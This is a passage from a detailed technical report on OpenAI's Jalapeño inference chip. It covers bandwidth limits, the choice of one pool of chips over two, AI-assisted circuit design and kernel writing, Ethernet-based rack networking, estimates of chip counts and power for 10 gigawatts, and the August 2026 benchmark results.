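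Operators can raise the ceiling by splitting a model across many chips, which read their shares at the same time. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about half a terabyte at 4 bits. OpenAI's engineers put the combined bandwidth of 128 chips at more than a petabyte a second, and from that calculated a ceiling of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second per user without speculative decoding. Their estimate was cautious, because 128 chips at 15.4 terabytes a second each have a combined bandwidth of nearly two petabytes a second, enough to read the whole model about 3,900 times a second.

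These figures for the trillion-parameter model assume that the chips read every parameter for every token. But Kimi K2.5, the model of that size in OpenAI's tests, is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. With one user, the chips have less to read, so the true ceiling is higher. The advantage shrinks with many users, because their tokens use different experts and the chips end up reading most of the model.

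OpenAI's actual speeds are lower. Its fastest run of Kimi K2.5 reached 694 tokens a second for one user, without speculative decoding. That is 18% of what 128 chips could do if they had to read the whole model for each token. However, Shan and colleagues describe tests with 8 chips and later 32 working together on one model. The ceiling for 32 chips would be about 990 tokens a second, which would put 694 at 70% of it. GPUs appear to fall further short of their theoretical speeds. According to Zartbot, most current systems built on chips such as Nvidia's B300 reach 100 to 200 tokens a second, against the same theoretical 1,000 to 2,000.

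The gap exists because reading the model is only part of the work. After each layer the cores and chips must exchange results, and more chips do not make this much faster. A rough formula for the time per token is

time = bytes read ÷ total bandwidth + layers × delay per layer

With 128 chips, half a terabyte to read, 60 layers and a delay of 10 microseconds per layer, reading takes about 0.25 milliseconds and the delays add 0.6, which allows about 1,170 tokens a second. Doubling the number of chips would raise the speed by only 17%, while halving the delay would raise it by more than 50%. The 10 microseconds are an assumption, but the calculation explains why the team worked so hard on memory paths and networks instead of simply adding bandwidth.

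In June, Ho predicted that the chip would run OpenAI's most important workloads "close to the hardware's theoretical limits". By August his team had acknowledged that real speeds were well below the bandwidth ceiling, according to ServeTheHome. Both statements can be true, because a large batch of requests can get close to the limits even if a single user's request does not. But when replies need to be as fast as possible, the delays that the design was meant to remove still slow them down.

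### One pool of chips or two

Since prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, an operator could give each phase its own chips, which is called disaggregation. One pool of chips processes the prompts and sends the KV caches to another pool, which generates the answers. Shan and colleagues say Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs benefit a good deal from disaggregation even when both pools contain the same chip, and they were surprised that OpenAI had decided against it.

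OpenAI's main reason is that the mix of work keeps changing. Suppose an operator has 100 chips, half for prefill and half for decode. Each chip does one unit of work a second, and each request needs one unit of prefill and one of decode, so the system handles 50 requests a second with every chip busy. Then users start pasting in long documents, and a request now needs 1.5 units of prefill and 0.5 of decode. The prefill pool can handle only 33 requests a second, and two-thirds of the decode pool is idle. A single pool of 100 chips that can do both would still handle 50. Specialised chips would have to be 50% faster to match it.

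The idle chips also use electricity, because their memory and network connections still need power. On Jalapeño, OpenAI can turn off the parts of each chip that the current phase doesn't need. That saves less power than turning off a whole chip, but no chip sits idle because it belongs to the wrong pool.

With separate pools, the KV cache must also cross the network. For Llama 3 70B, the cache of an 8,000-token prompt would take about 4 milliseconds to transfer at 600 gigabytes a second, the speed of a Jalapeño's links within its rack. The cache of a 128,000-token prompt would take about 72 milliseconds. Delays on a working service can be much longer. Zartbot reports that on one online service with separate pools, changing only the transfer protocol cut the time to the first token by 40%.

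Speculative decoding makes separation harder still. The small draft model and the main model alternate many times a second, and if they ran in different pools, the messages between them could take up the time saved by guessing. OpenAI runs both on the same chips. Zartbot thinks OpenAI's account of the phases is too simple because it groups ordinary decode with the checking of guesses. Checking processes several tokens each time it reads the weights, so it needs a different balance of arithmetic and bandwidth. This objection strengthens OpenAI's case, because more distinct phases would mean more pools to keep in balance.

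Separate pools still make sense where demand is large, steady and predictable. The operator can then choose the right split once and keep both pools busy, and each chip can leave out what its phase doesn't need. Shan and colleagues add that avoiding cache transfers mainly saves power and time per request. An operator willing to use more power and take longer per request can sometimes use its hardware more fully by transferring caches.

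Nvidia is betting on specialised chips. Its Vera Rubin systems combine Rubin GPUs with the Groq 3, a processor for fast decode. The Groq 3 relies on SRAM, a fast but bulky kind of on-chip memory. A tray of eight Groq chips has 1.2 petabytes a second of SRAM bandwidth but only 4 gigabytes of SRAM, according to Nvidia. Eight Jalapeños have about a tenth of the bandwidth and more than 400 times the capacity. A half-terabyte model would fit on three Jalapeños but would need 125 trays of Groq chips to fit in SRAM alone. Nvidia therefore has to divide the work between different chips and keep them in balance, but it gets bandwidth that HBM can't match.

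Peddie writes in *OpenAI's Jalapeño* that a single pool gives consistently higher utilisation in real use. OpenAI's published tests can't confirm that, because they all used prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, and the argument for a single pool depends on what happens when those proportions change. OpenAI does know its own traffic, and Shan and colleagues say that the proportions have shifted considerably as models moved from answering questions to reasoning and then to acting as agents. The decision is also easy to reverse. Because every Jalapeño can do both jobs, OpenAI could divide its fleet in software if demand settled, whereas a company with two kinds of chip could not easily merge them.

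### The price of the design

Prefetching makes the chip's speed hard to predict. With a scratchpad, a programmer can work out when each transfer will finish, but with a cache the timing depends on what the core requested earlier, what is still in the cache and which instructions ran ahead. OpenAI describes Jalapeño as a predictable target for programmers. That is fair for where data is held, since software decides which slice holds what, but less so for when it arrives. Shan and colleagues warn that the chip's theoretical full speed may be hard to reach with real programs.

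OpenAI uses its coding model, Codex, to search for the best prefetching pattern for each matrix shape. The search needs good measurements. OpenAI's simulator predicts the chip's speed to within 5%, but A0 could record only limited traces of its internal activity. B0 records much more, which should make slow programs easier to diagnose.

OpenAI also gave up the option of using Jalapeño for training. Training usually needs more precise numbers than inference, and the chip reaches its top speed only with 4-bit numbers, which Tom's Hardware thinks may not be precise enough. If OpenAI needs more training capacity than it expected, it can't simply switch these chips to training as it could with GPUs. Google accepted a similar restriction with the eighth generation of TPUs it presented at the same conference, which has one chip for training and another for serving models.

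Jalapeño's restriction to inference may matter less than it seems, because part of training is itself inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training then adjusts its parameters according to how well the attempts did. OpenAI could use Jalapeño to generate the attempts and GPUs to adjust the parameters.

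## How AI models helped design and program the chip

OpenAI used its own models to improve some of Jalapeño's circuits before the tape-out and to write much of its software afterwards. When the companies unveiled the chip in June 2026, they said AI had helped them go from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which they believed was a record for advanced, high-performance chips.

### What the nine months count

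The nine months ran from about February 2025 to the tape-out in November. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI's engineers at Hot Chips counted from the first register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what each circuit does in each clock cycle. The count therefore leaves out the earlier stage in which the team decided what kind of chip to build. OpenAI used the phrase "design to production" in a summary line of its June announcement, which is misleading because the company was still qualifying the chip for production in August 2026.

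Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. The count would be about 19 months if it started when Altman recalls the work with Broadcom beginning.

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL, about February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | about 16 |
| Start of joint work with Broadcom, about April 2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | about 19 |
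| First RTL, about February 2025 | Planned first deployment, end of 2026 | about 22 |

Designing a custom chip from scratch typically takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeno inference processor*. Techtime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* gives the same range for an advanced chip, and says it often takes longer. Neither article says when that period begins, but "from scratch" would normally include the architecture, so the 16-month count is the fairer comparison. It is two to eight months shorter than usual. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, writes that OpenAI cut typical timelines in half, which is true only of the nine-month count.

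Google's first TPU makes the record look less certain. Its engineers reported in 2017 that they had designed, verified, built and deployed it in 15 months, and they had no language models. That chip was much simpler than Jalapeño and was made with an older manufacturing process, so OpenAI can still claim a record for advanced chips. But Google's 15 months include manufacturing and installation, while OpenAI's nine do not. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also cautions that reaching tape-out in nine months does not mean having a finished product in that time.

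### The design loop

OpenAI's team settled the chip's specification iteratively as it built the chip, rather than finishing the specification beforehand.

1. Engineers simulate a piece of real work, such as the attention step of a language model, on a software model of the planned chip, and look for the places where it loses time.
2. They change the circuit description to fix the problem.
3. A synthesis program converts the description into standard cells, the small ready-made logic gates that a factory can print. It reports how much area they take up, how quickly signals pass through them and how much power they need. Engineers call these measures PPA, for power, performance and area.
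4. Verification software checks that the circuit still gives the right answers, while physical design works out where the cells and wires go on the die.
5. The team uses the results to decide what to change next, and starts again.

A shorter loop lets the team try more versions before the RTL freeze, when the circuit description becomes final. OpenAI's engineers said they made major changes up to the day of the freeze. They wrote circuits in XLS, a hardware language in which an engineer describes what a circuit should compute and leaves much of the cycle-by-cycle detail to software.

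As of June, the companies had not disclosed which of these tasks the models helped with, as Techtime noted. In August, OpenAI said that AI had explored different implementations, shortened measurement and verification, and improved the arithmetic circuits. It gave more detail in November in its report *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (2026). The team had started using GPT-4o on Jalapeño in early 2025, about when the nine months began, according to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news article on the report from 凤凰网. In the vector units, models reworked the adders, the multipliers, the circuits that convert between number formats, and how the work is divided into clock cycles. In the matrix engine, they redesigned circuits for floating-point arithmetic and for multiplying and adding low-precision numbers.

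Arithmetic circuits suit this method because software can check them thoroughly. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 4.3 billion possible pairs of inputs, and a computer can try them all, so nobody has to take a model's odd-looking design on trust. The synthesis program then measures whether the design is any better. A choice of architecture can't be tested as quickly, because its merits depend on AI models that may not exist yet.

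### The measured gains

At Hot Chips, OpenAI reported a 56% improvement over a human baseline for a circuit that multiplies numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. ServeTheHome lists this among the gains in power, performance and area but doesn't specify which of the three improved by 56%. The November report describes a multiplier that takes up about 15% less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. Its area multiplied by its delay would be about 57% lower, close to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI has not said whether the two are the same circuit, so the match may be a coincidence. A redesigned adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles.

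The savings are smaller for whole units. In August, OpenAI said that AI had made the matrix engine 10% smaller and the vector units 8% smaller. Shan and colleagues report that the new blocks also had better timing and power than the initial ones. By November, the figure for the vector units had risen to about 13%, while the matrix engine's was still about 10%. The November figures are OpenAI's estimates of standard-cell area, which normally excludes memory blocks. If the August figure for the vector units included their memory, that could explain the difference.

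OpenAI did not give the manufacturing variation, voltage and temperature it assumed in August, which affect how large a circuit must be to reach a given speed. It is also unclear how much effort had gone into the human versions, and a first draft is easier to shrink by 10% than a circuit that specialists have spent months refining. The effect on the whole chip also depends on how much of the die these units occupy. If they filled 30% of it, making them 10% smaller would free only 3% of the die. OpenAI did confirm the changes on finished chips, so the savings were not just simulated.

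Brockman said in October 2025 that the models had improved parts that human engineers had already optimised. By his account, in Business Insider's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, experts who later looked at the changes recognised many as ones they had expected to make, but getting to them would have taken another month.

OpenAI's work with AMD is a better test of whether models can improve mature designs. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD had already optimised heavily, and improved their power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this took less than five months, compared with about a year for similar progress by the usual methods. AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacturing. It also confirmed improvements of less than 10% in blocks of its next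 flagship processor. The 14% figure is for the best block, but these gains are about as large as those on Jalapeño, which suggests that the models can improve more than a new team's early drafts.

Other companies have tried having AI design a whole processor. Devtake's *An AI agent built a working RISC-V CPU from a 219-word prompt* reports that the start-up Verkor gave its agent a 219-word specification and had a layout ready for manufacturing 12 hours later. The processor reached 1.48 gigahertz on a simulated 7-nanometre process and performed roughly like a cheap Intel chip from 2010. Verkor's agent did far more of the work than OpenAI's models did on Jalapeño, but the processor was tiny and of a well-understood kind. In October 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys, a leading supplier of chip-design software, announced a model that will operate such software (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner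 to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*).

### Kernels and Gluon

A finished chip needs kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations of a model, such as matrix multiplication or attention. A kernel determines which core handles which numbers and when the data arrives. Suppose a core must process 100 blocks of data, and fetching and computing each take one microsecond per block. A simple kernel that finishes computing one block before fetching the next takes 200 microseconds. A better kernel fetches each block while the core is working on the previous one, and takes 101 microseconds.

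OpenAI had to start from scratch on kernels for Jalapeño, whereas Nvidia's customers can take most of theirs from libraries that engineers have refined for years. OpenAI's engineers write the kernels in Gluon, a language the company built on top of Triton, its earlier language for programming GPUs. In both, the programmer writes one program, and many copies of it run on different parts of the data. Triton's compiler makes most of the decisions about the hardware, while Gluon leaves more of them to the programmer, including which matrix instructions to use, when to move data and where to wait for it.

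Gluon also lets the programmer set the layout, the rule for which piece of hardware holds which number. For example, eight numbers, labelled 0 to 7, might be split among four cores that hold two each. One layout gives each core two consecutive numbers, so number 5 goes to the third core. Another deals the numbers out in turn, like cards, so number 5 goes to the second core. In binary, 5 is 101. The first layout uses the first two digits to choose the core, and the second uses the last two. Changing from one layout to the other rearranges the digits, so software can work out where every number must go and prove that none will get lost. OpenAI's engineers generalised this idea into a system called Linear Layouts, which Gluon uses.

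On Jalapeño, each Gluon program controls one physical core. Shan and colleagues infer that the program stays on that core and processes several blocks of data in an order the programmer chooses. On a GPU, the hardware usually assigns this work. OpenAI's approach gives the programmer more control but also much more to plan. A model spread over 32 chips occupies 2,048 core slices, and the programmer must decide what each slice stores and when it exchanges results with the others.

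OpenAI intended AI to do most of this planning. The chip keeps data in known places and makes communication between cores explicit, so a model can change one part of a kernel and test the effect. As with the circuits, software can check each attempt for errors and measure its speed. The engineers start with a correct but slow kernel, and an internal AI system then looks for faster versions.

### What the models achieved as programmers

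OpenAI had not planned to run GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.5 on Jalapeño in production. Using Codex with its GPT-Astra model, the team brought all three to high performance within two months. DeepSeek R1 was the least familiar. It uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the KV cache, and OpenAI had no kernel for this method until it prepared this test. Shan and colleagues say that Codex wrote efficient kernels without intervention from OpenAI's kernel engineers. In less than two weeks, the team also more than doubled the chip's throughput at some response speeds.

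Kernels must be correct as well as fast. Some of Jalapeño's kernels run to about 3,000 lines, and OpenAI tests them with correctness checks and a sanitizer, a tool that looks for programming errors. Shan and colleagues confirmed that all three models scored about as well on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips when tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This rules out serious faults, but such an easy test might miss small numerical errors.

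OpenAI also compared AI-written code with code its experts had already written for the chip. On selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of GPT-OSS, the AI versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. The whole model would speed up by less, about 20% to 29% if those blocks took half of its running time. OpenAI has not said what share they take, how it selected them or how long the experts had worked on their versions. The experts were also new to the chip. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up an important kernel for training Gemini by 23%, on hardware Google's engineers knew well. OpenAI's gain may be larger partly because its experts' code had more room for improvement.

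### AI or Broadcom, money and a clean start

Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as evidence that AI speeds up chip design. They also credit OpenAI's spending, its practical design choices and a very strong team, whose leaders had worked on Google's TPUs. Starting from scratch may also have helped.

Broadcom reuses a lot of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next, which Tom's Hardware gives as another possible explanation for the speed. OpenAI could therefore concentrate on the new parts.

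Meta and Microsoft also had money and partners, but they still had difficulties with their own chips. That doesn't show that AI made the difference at OpenAI, because the teams and the designs differed as well.

Brockman's estimate of weeks is the best clue to how much time AI saved before the tape-out. OpenAI took 16 months, which is two to eight months less than usual, so AI probably explains some of the gap, while experience, a narrow purpose and Broadcom's existing circuits explain much of the rest. The models of early 2025 were far weaker than those OpenAI used on AMD's designs, so OpenAI's second chip, which was deep in development by August 2026, should give a better idea of how much time AI can save.

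AI seems to have mattered more to the chip's software than to its design. Broadcom had no ready-made kernels to offer, and the OpenAI models used for the software were at least a year newer than those used for the design.

### The software risk

Analysts disagree about how much software risk remains. Shan and colleagues consider the software already proven and expect most of the remaining problems in hardware. TechInsights considers the software's immaturity a weak point. In August, OpenAI listed "maturing the software" among its unfinished work.

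Part of the disagreement is about what counts as software. The tests showed that OpenAI can produce good kernels quickly. A service with millions of users also needs programs that direct each request to the right chips, reuse the caches of earlier conversations and keep running when a chip fails. OpenAI tested single prompts with single answers, which put little strain on these programs.

Each new family of models will also need new kernels. This is less work for OpenAI than for a company that sells chips to many customers, because OpenAI mostly runs its own models and knows their design long before release. If Codex struggled to write kernels for an unfamiliar design, OpenAI could run that model on GPUs until the kernels were ready, but its Jalapeño chips could run only older models in the meantime.

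## The racks, the network and the number of chips in 10 gigawatts

OpenAI will install Jalapeño in pairs of racks. One rack holds 128 accelerators, and the other holds the ordinary computers that feed them. Together they draw about 160 kilowatts, which allows a rough estimate of how many chips 10 gigawatts would power.

### Inside the two racks

The accelerator rack holds 16 trays of eight Jalapeños each, plus eight trays of network switches, according to Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's labs. The rack beside it holds 16 host computers, one for each accelerator tray. Each host receives requests from the data centre's network and sends the work to its eight accelerators over eight cables that run across the front of the racks. Each host has two AMD server processors and 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. The trays are named after curry dishes, with Katsu for the hosts, Vindaloo for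 the accelerators and Chana for the switches.

The accelerator rack draws 130 kilowatts. Its 128 chips would use about 90 of those at their rated 700 watts each. The rest presumably goes to the switches, cooling equipment inside the rack and losses in converting the voltage. The host rack draws 31 kilowatts in production, but its power supply has to allow for 50.

Celestica, which makes the boards and assembles the racks, also worked with OpenAI on the design of the complete system. Broadcom supplies the switch chips.

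### Within a rack: 128 chips and six switches

Each Jalapeño has 32 network lanes, and each lane carries 200 gigabits a second in each direction. The chip uses 24 of them for the local network inside its rack, which gives it 4,800 gigabits, or 600 gigabytes, a second.

Six of the eight switch trays belong to the local network. Each holds one Tomahawk 6, a Broadcom Ethernet switch chip that can handle 102.4 terabits a second, according to insideHPC's *Broadcom Ships Tomahawk 6 102.4 Tbps Switch* (2025). That is 512 lanes of 200 gigabits a second. Each of the rack's 128 accelerators runs four lanes to each of the six switches, which uses all 512 lanes on every switch.

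Any accelerator can therefore reach any other through a single switch. Broadcom's Del Vecchio told All About Circuits that designers want "just a single switch hop" to keep delays short and congestion manageable. A Tomahawk 6 could connect up to 512 accelerators this way if each used only one of the switch's lanes. But OpenAI would then need 24 switches to give each accelerator the same total speed, and the accelerators would fill four racks.

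OpenAI can build the local network from copper because it stays inside one rack, and copper carries such fast signals only a short way. The links run through 6,144 pairs of wires in a backplane, a panel of cables behind the trays, much as in Nvidia's racks. Copper does not need transceivers, the devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. Transceivers add cost, use power and sometimes fail.

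OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips that the faster local links are for tensor parallelism, which splits each large matrix in a model across the chips. The chips then add up their partial results, as the core slices do within one chip. They do this many times for every token, so the speed of the links directly affects how long the user waits.

If a layer's output is 8,192 numbers of two bytes each per token, and the chips are generating one token for each of 64 users, the output totals about a megabyte. To add up the partial results by the usual method, each chip sends about twice that much data, which takes 3.5 microseconds at 600 gigabytes a second. With two such exchanges in each of 60 layers, sending data takes about 0.4 milliseconds per token. At 200 gigabytes a second, it would take nearly 1.3 milliseconds. Jalapeño's fastest published run of Kimi K2.5 took 1.44 milliseconds per token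 in total, though with a single user.

### Across 16 racks: 2,048 chips

The other eight lanes give each chip 200 gigabytes a second on a global network that joins up to 16 racks. A full system has 2,048 accelerators, 432 tebibytes of high-bandwidth memory and a peak speed of 27 exaflops (27 million trillion operations a second), according to ServeTheHome.

A message to another rack travels over the copper backplane to one of the two remaining switch trays. The switch passes it to a transceiver on the front of the tray, which sends it out of the rack as light. A switch in the destination rack receives it and delivers it over copper to the right chip. The message passes through two switches instead of one, and is converted between electricity and light twice.

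Shan and colleagues think that each global tray contains two Tomahawk 6 chips, and the bandwidth figures support this. The 128 accelerators in a rack send 204.8 terabits a second into the global network, and the switches need the same capacity again for the optical links out of the rack. Four Tomahawk 6 chips provide exactly that total, 409.6 terabits a second. Each rack would also need 128 transceivers of 1.6 terabits a second, one for each accelerator.

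Shan and colleagues also think the light passes through an optical circuit switch in each rack. This kind of switch steers a beam from one fibre to another without reading the data, so operators could change which racks are connected without moving cables. OpenAI has not confirmed this part of the design.

OpenAI intends the slower global links for expert parallelism, which puts different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. The chip handling a token sends it to the chips with the right experts and waits for their results. If a chip is handling four users' tokens and each goes to eight experts, the chip sends about half a megabyte per layer, using the same two-byte numbers as before. That takes 2.6 microseconds even at 200 gigabytes a second. The traffic is difficult to handle because it comes in bursts and can go to any chip in the system.

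That unpredictability is a reason to use switches rather than direct links between chips. Google's TPUs connect directly to their neighbours in a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. *RailX* (2025), a paper on network design, describes the torus as a natural fit for tensor parallelism and other older ways of splitting a model, but notes that as models have grown, more kinds of splitting have come into use, including expert parallelism. In a torus, a token travelling to a distant expert has to pass through the chips in between.

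One rack has enough memory for any model OpenAI is likely to run soon. Its 128 chips hold about 30 terabytes, while a model with 20 trillion parameters would take up about 10 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. KV caches could fill the rest. With a cache as large per token as Llama 3 70B's, a conversation of 4 million tokens would need 1.3 terabytes, so about 15 such conversations would use up the remaining memory. Shan and colleagues think the large network gives OpenAI room to run models of 10 to 20 trillion parameters and conversations of 2 to 4 million tokens if needed. They consider this cheap because the scale-up network makes up only about 10% of the system's cost.

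The published tests, however, used at most 32 chips on one model, a quarter of a rack. They didn't measure how well the global network performs when 2,048 chips send bursts of tokens to one another.

### Why Ethernet

Nvidia connects the GPUs in its racks with NVLink, which it designed itself. Ethernet has long been the usual choice for scale-out, but using it for scale-up is newer. Keysight's *ESUN Gives Up the IP Header* (2026) explains that the question of using Ethernet this way arose as scale-up networks grew from a handful of GPUs to a thousand or more across several racks.

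The companies have given only general reasons for the choice, such as good performance for the cost. OpenAI could also draw on its own experience with MRC, a protocol it uses to run very large GPU clusters over Ethernet, according to Converge Digest's *Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Redesigns Ethernet for 100,000-GPU AI Clusters*. MRC can split one 800-gigabit connection into eight slower ones and send each through a separate set of switches. Jalapeño's rack uses the same idea on a small scale, spreading each accelerator's lanes over six switches.

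Switch size is a more concrete advantage. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, a presentation by a Broadcom engineer (Vaidya, 2026), puts the largest proprietary scale-up switch at 28.8 terabits a second, compared with 102.4 for Tomahawk 6. At 200 gigabits a second per lane, the smaller switch has 144 lanes, enough for one from each of 128 accelerators. OpenAI would need 24 of these switches to replace its six Tomahawk 6 switches.

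Ethernet also leaves OpenAI freer to change suppliers, though for now this freedom is mostly theoretical because Broadcom supplies all the Ethernet equipment in the racks. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware designs, released a specification for scale-up Ethernet called ESUN in early 2026. The ESUN group's 12 founding members included OpenAI, Broadcom, Cisco, Marvell and Nvidia, according to Converge Digest's *OCP Releases ESUN 1.0 Spec for Ethernet-Based Scale-Up AI Fabrics* (2026). ESUN separates the design of the accelerator from the Ethernet layer beneath it, so a company can change one without redesigning the other. Jalapeño can't have been designed to the finished specification, because it went to the factory in November 2025, a month after the ESUN group started work.

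One of ordinary Ethernet's weaknesses in this role is that every packet carries long address labels, or headers, because Ethernet was made for networks of unknown size and shape. The Ethernet and internet headers together take 34 bytes. They use about a third of the link's capacity if a packet holds 64 bytes of data, and 6% if it holds 512. ESUN shortens the headers, since a closed network with a fixed layout has little need for internet addresses.

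Lost packets are a bigger problem, because one missing piece can hold up every chip that is waiting for the sum. An ordinary Ethernet switch discards packets when its buffer is full, and the sender may detect the loss late. Vaidya describes two remedies. With credit-based flow control, the receiver reports how much free space it has, and the sender never sends more than that. With link-level retry, the sender on each cable numbers its packets and the receiver checks them on arrival. If packet 2 is damaged, the receiver immediately requests it again, and the sender resends everything from packet 2 onward. OpenAI has not said which of these methods Jalapeño uses.

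The delay inside the switch seems to matter less. Vaidya puts it at under 250 nanoseconds for Tomahawk Ultra, a Broadcom switch built for short delays. At 250 nanoseconds, 120 exchanges per token would add 0.03 milliseconds, or 2% of Jalapeño's fastest time on Kimi K2.5. OpenAI chose Tomahawk 6 instead, which has twice the bandwidth. Even if its delay were four times as long, it would add only 8%.

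The main disadvantage of OpenAI's design compared with Nvidia's is lower network bandwidth per chip. NVLink gives each GB300 GPU 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, 50% more than Jalapeño's local links, though it joins 72 GPUs in a rack instead of 128. The gap comes from the number of lanes used for local links, not from Ethernet. OpenAI reserved a quarter of its lanes for the global network, and it could have added more lanes by using more switches and cables.

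### How many chips

The number of chips in 10 gigawatts follows from the power of the two racks:

160 kilowatts ÷ 128 chips = 1.25 kilowatts per chip

10 gigawatts ÷ 1.25 kilowatts = 8 million chips

The 1.25 kilowatts include each chip's share of the switches and host computers.

The estimate of 8 million chips assumes that the 10 gigawatts cover only the racks, which the companies have not confirmed. If the 10 gigawatts cover whole data centres, they must also include power for cooling and losses between the grid and the racks. Adding a fifth to the racks' power for these brings the total to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so 10 gigawatts would be enough for about 6.7 million chips.

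A data centre must also be able to supply the most power its equipment might draw, which is usually more than the equipment draws in practice. Counting the full 50 kilowatts set aside for the host rack raises the pair's total to 180 kilowatts. The table gives the results for 10 gigawatts, for a single 2,048-chip system, and for the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño that Tan expects in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

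| What the power covers | Power per chip | Chips in 10 GW | Chips in 1.3 GW | Power of a 2,048-chip system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks, as drawn in production (160 kW) | 1.25 kW | 8.0 million | 1.04 million | 2.6 MW |
| The same, plus a fifth for cooling and losses | 1.50 kW | 6.7 million | 0.87 million | 3.1 MW |
| Racks, as provisioned (180 kW) | 1.41 kW | 7.1 million | 0.92 million | 2.9 MW |
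| The same, plus a fifth for cooling and losses | 1.69 kW | 5.9 million | 0.77 million | 3.5 MW |

The count could also be higher, because in OpenAI's tests the chip never drew more than 550 watts for long. If the rack's 130-kilowatt figure is based on chips running at 700 watts, real racks would draw about 19 kilowatts less, and 10 gigawatts of them would hold about 9 million chips. A range of 6 to 9 million covers all these cases.

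At 8 million accelerators, OpenAI would need 62,500 pairs of racks, or about 3,900 full-size systems of 2,048 chips each. The racks would contain 2 million AMD processors and, if Shan and colleagues are right about the global trays, 625,000 Tomahawk 6 chips. The number of Tomahawk chips helps explain why Broadcom wanted to supply the network as well as the accelerator.

OpenAI won't build 8 million Jalapeños, however, because it plans to fill much of the 10 gigawatts with later chips. Nobody outside the two companies knows how much power those will need. OpenAI wants its second generation to do more work per watt, but a more efficient chip can still draw more power. Nvidia's power ratings rose from 1,200 watts for the GB200 to at least 1,800 for Rubin. If OpenAI installed 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño and filled the other 8.7 with a successor that needed 2.5 kilowatts per chip, it would have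 about 4.5 million chips. Those could still do more work than 8 million Jalapeños, so the number of chips is a poor measure of how much computing capacity OpenAI would get.

### A year of electricity

Running 10 gigawatts all year would take 87.6 terawatt-hours. US utility-scale power plants generated about 4,180 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to the US Energy Information Administration, so the programme would use about 2% of that amount. One Jalapeño chip, with its share of the racks, would use about 11,000 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly as much as an average American home.

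The real total depends on how busy the racks are and on what the 10 gigawatts cover. If average draw were 80% of the maximum, the total would fall to 70 terawatt-hours. If the 10 gigawatts covered only the racks and they ran at full power, cooling and losses would raise the total to 105 terawatt-hours.

OpenAI and Broadcom have not said where the electricity will come from. In June 2026 OpenAI named Microsoft as one of the data-centre partners, but it did not name a power plant or type of fuel. The source will probably differ from site to site.

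Where the grid can't deliver enough power in time, gas is the likely stopgap. Shan and colleagues report that operators are already installing gas turbines and other generators on their own sites. Elon Musk's xAI relies heavily on such generators at its Colossus 2 data centre because the grid connection is so far behind. OpenAI's partners could do the same for Jalapeño, but they would have to obtain turbines as well as chips.

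## The speed and efficiency tests of August 2026

OpenAI published Jalapeño's first test results on 25 August 2026, the day of the Hot Chips talk. The company had run three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on the chip and compared its performance with that of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. At its most efficient, Jalapeño processed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per kilowatt as the Nvidia chips. Its fastest replies also arrived 1.7 to 3.6 times faster.

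### How the tests worked

OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, the firm Shan and colleagues write for. It ran the benchmark on GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion parameters. Each prompt had about 8,000 tokens and each answer about 1,000. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI picked GPT-OSS to test the limits of speed, DeepSeek R1 because it works well with speculative decoding, and Kimi K2.5 to see how well a model runs across many chips.

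No system can deliver its highest speed and its highest throughput at the same time. Going from one user to hundreds raises the chips' total output but makes each user wait longer. InferenceX therefore tests many settings and keeps those that no other setting beats on both speed and throughput. These form a curve called the Pareto frontier. OpenAI compared Jalapeño's curve with the best results that other accelerators had achieved by July 2026.

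OpenAI measured throughput in "mixed" tokens per second per kilowatt. Mixed tokens appear to be prompt and answer tokens added together, so about eight in nine come from prompts. The kilowatts refer to rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

A watt is one joule per second, so tokens per second per watt equals tokens per joule. OpenAI's engineers treat tokens per joule and the time until the last token of a reply arrives as the two measures that matter. Tokens per joule is a fair way to compare chips only when they run the same model on the same kind of request, because larger models use more energy per token, and generating an answer uses more energy per token than processing a prompt.

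Testers also calculate efficiency differently. InferenceX normally divides answer tokens by the power of the chips that do the decoding. CoreWeave, a cloud company that tested Nvidia's Rubin in July, divided them by the power of all the chips. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) had to convert their own data before comparing it with CoreWeave's.

OpenAI ran the tests itself, as Constantin pointed out in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* (2026). Shan and colleagues watched InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the answers were about as accurate as those from Nvidia's chips. But they did not run the full benchmark, and OpenAI supplied all the numbers.

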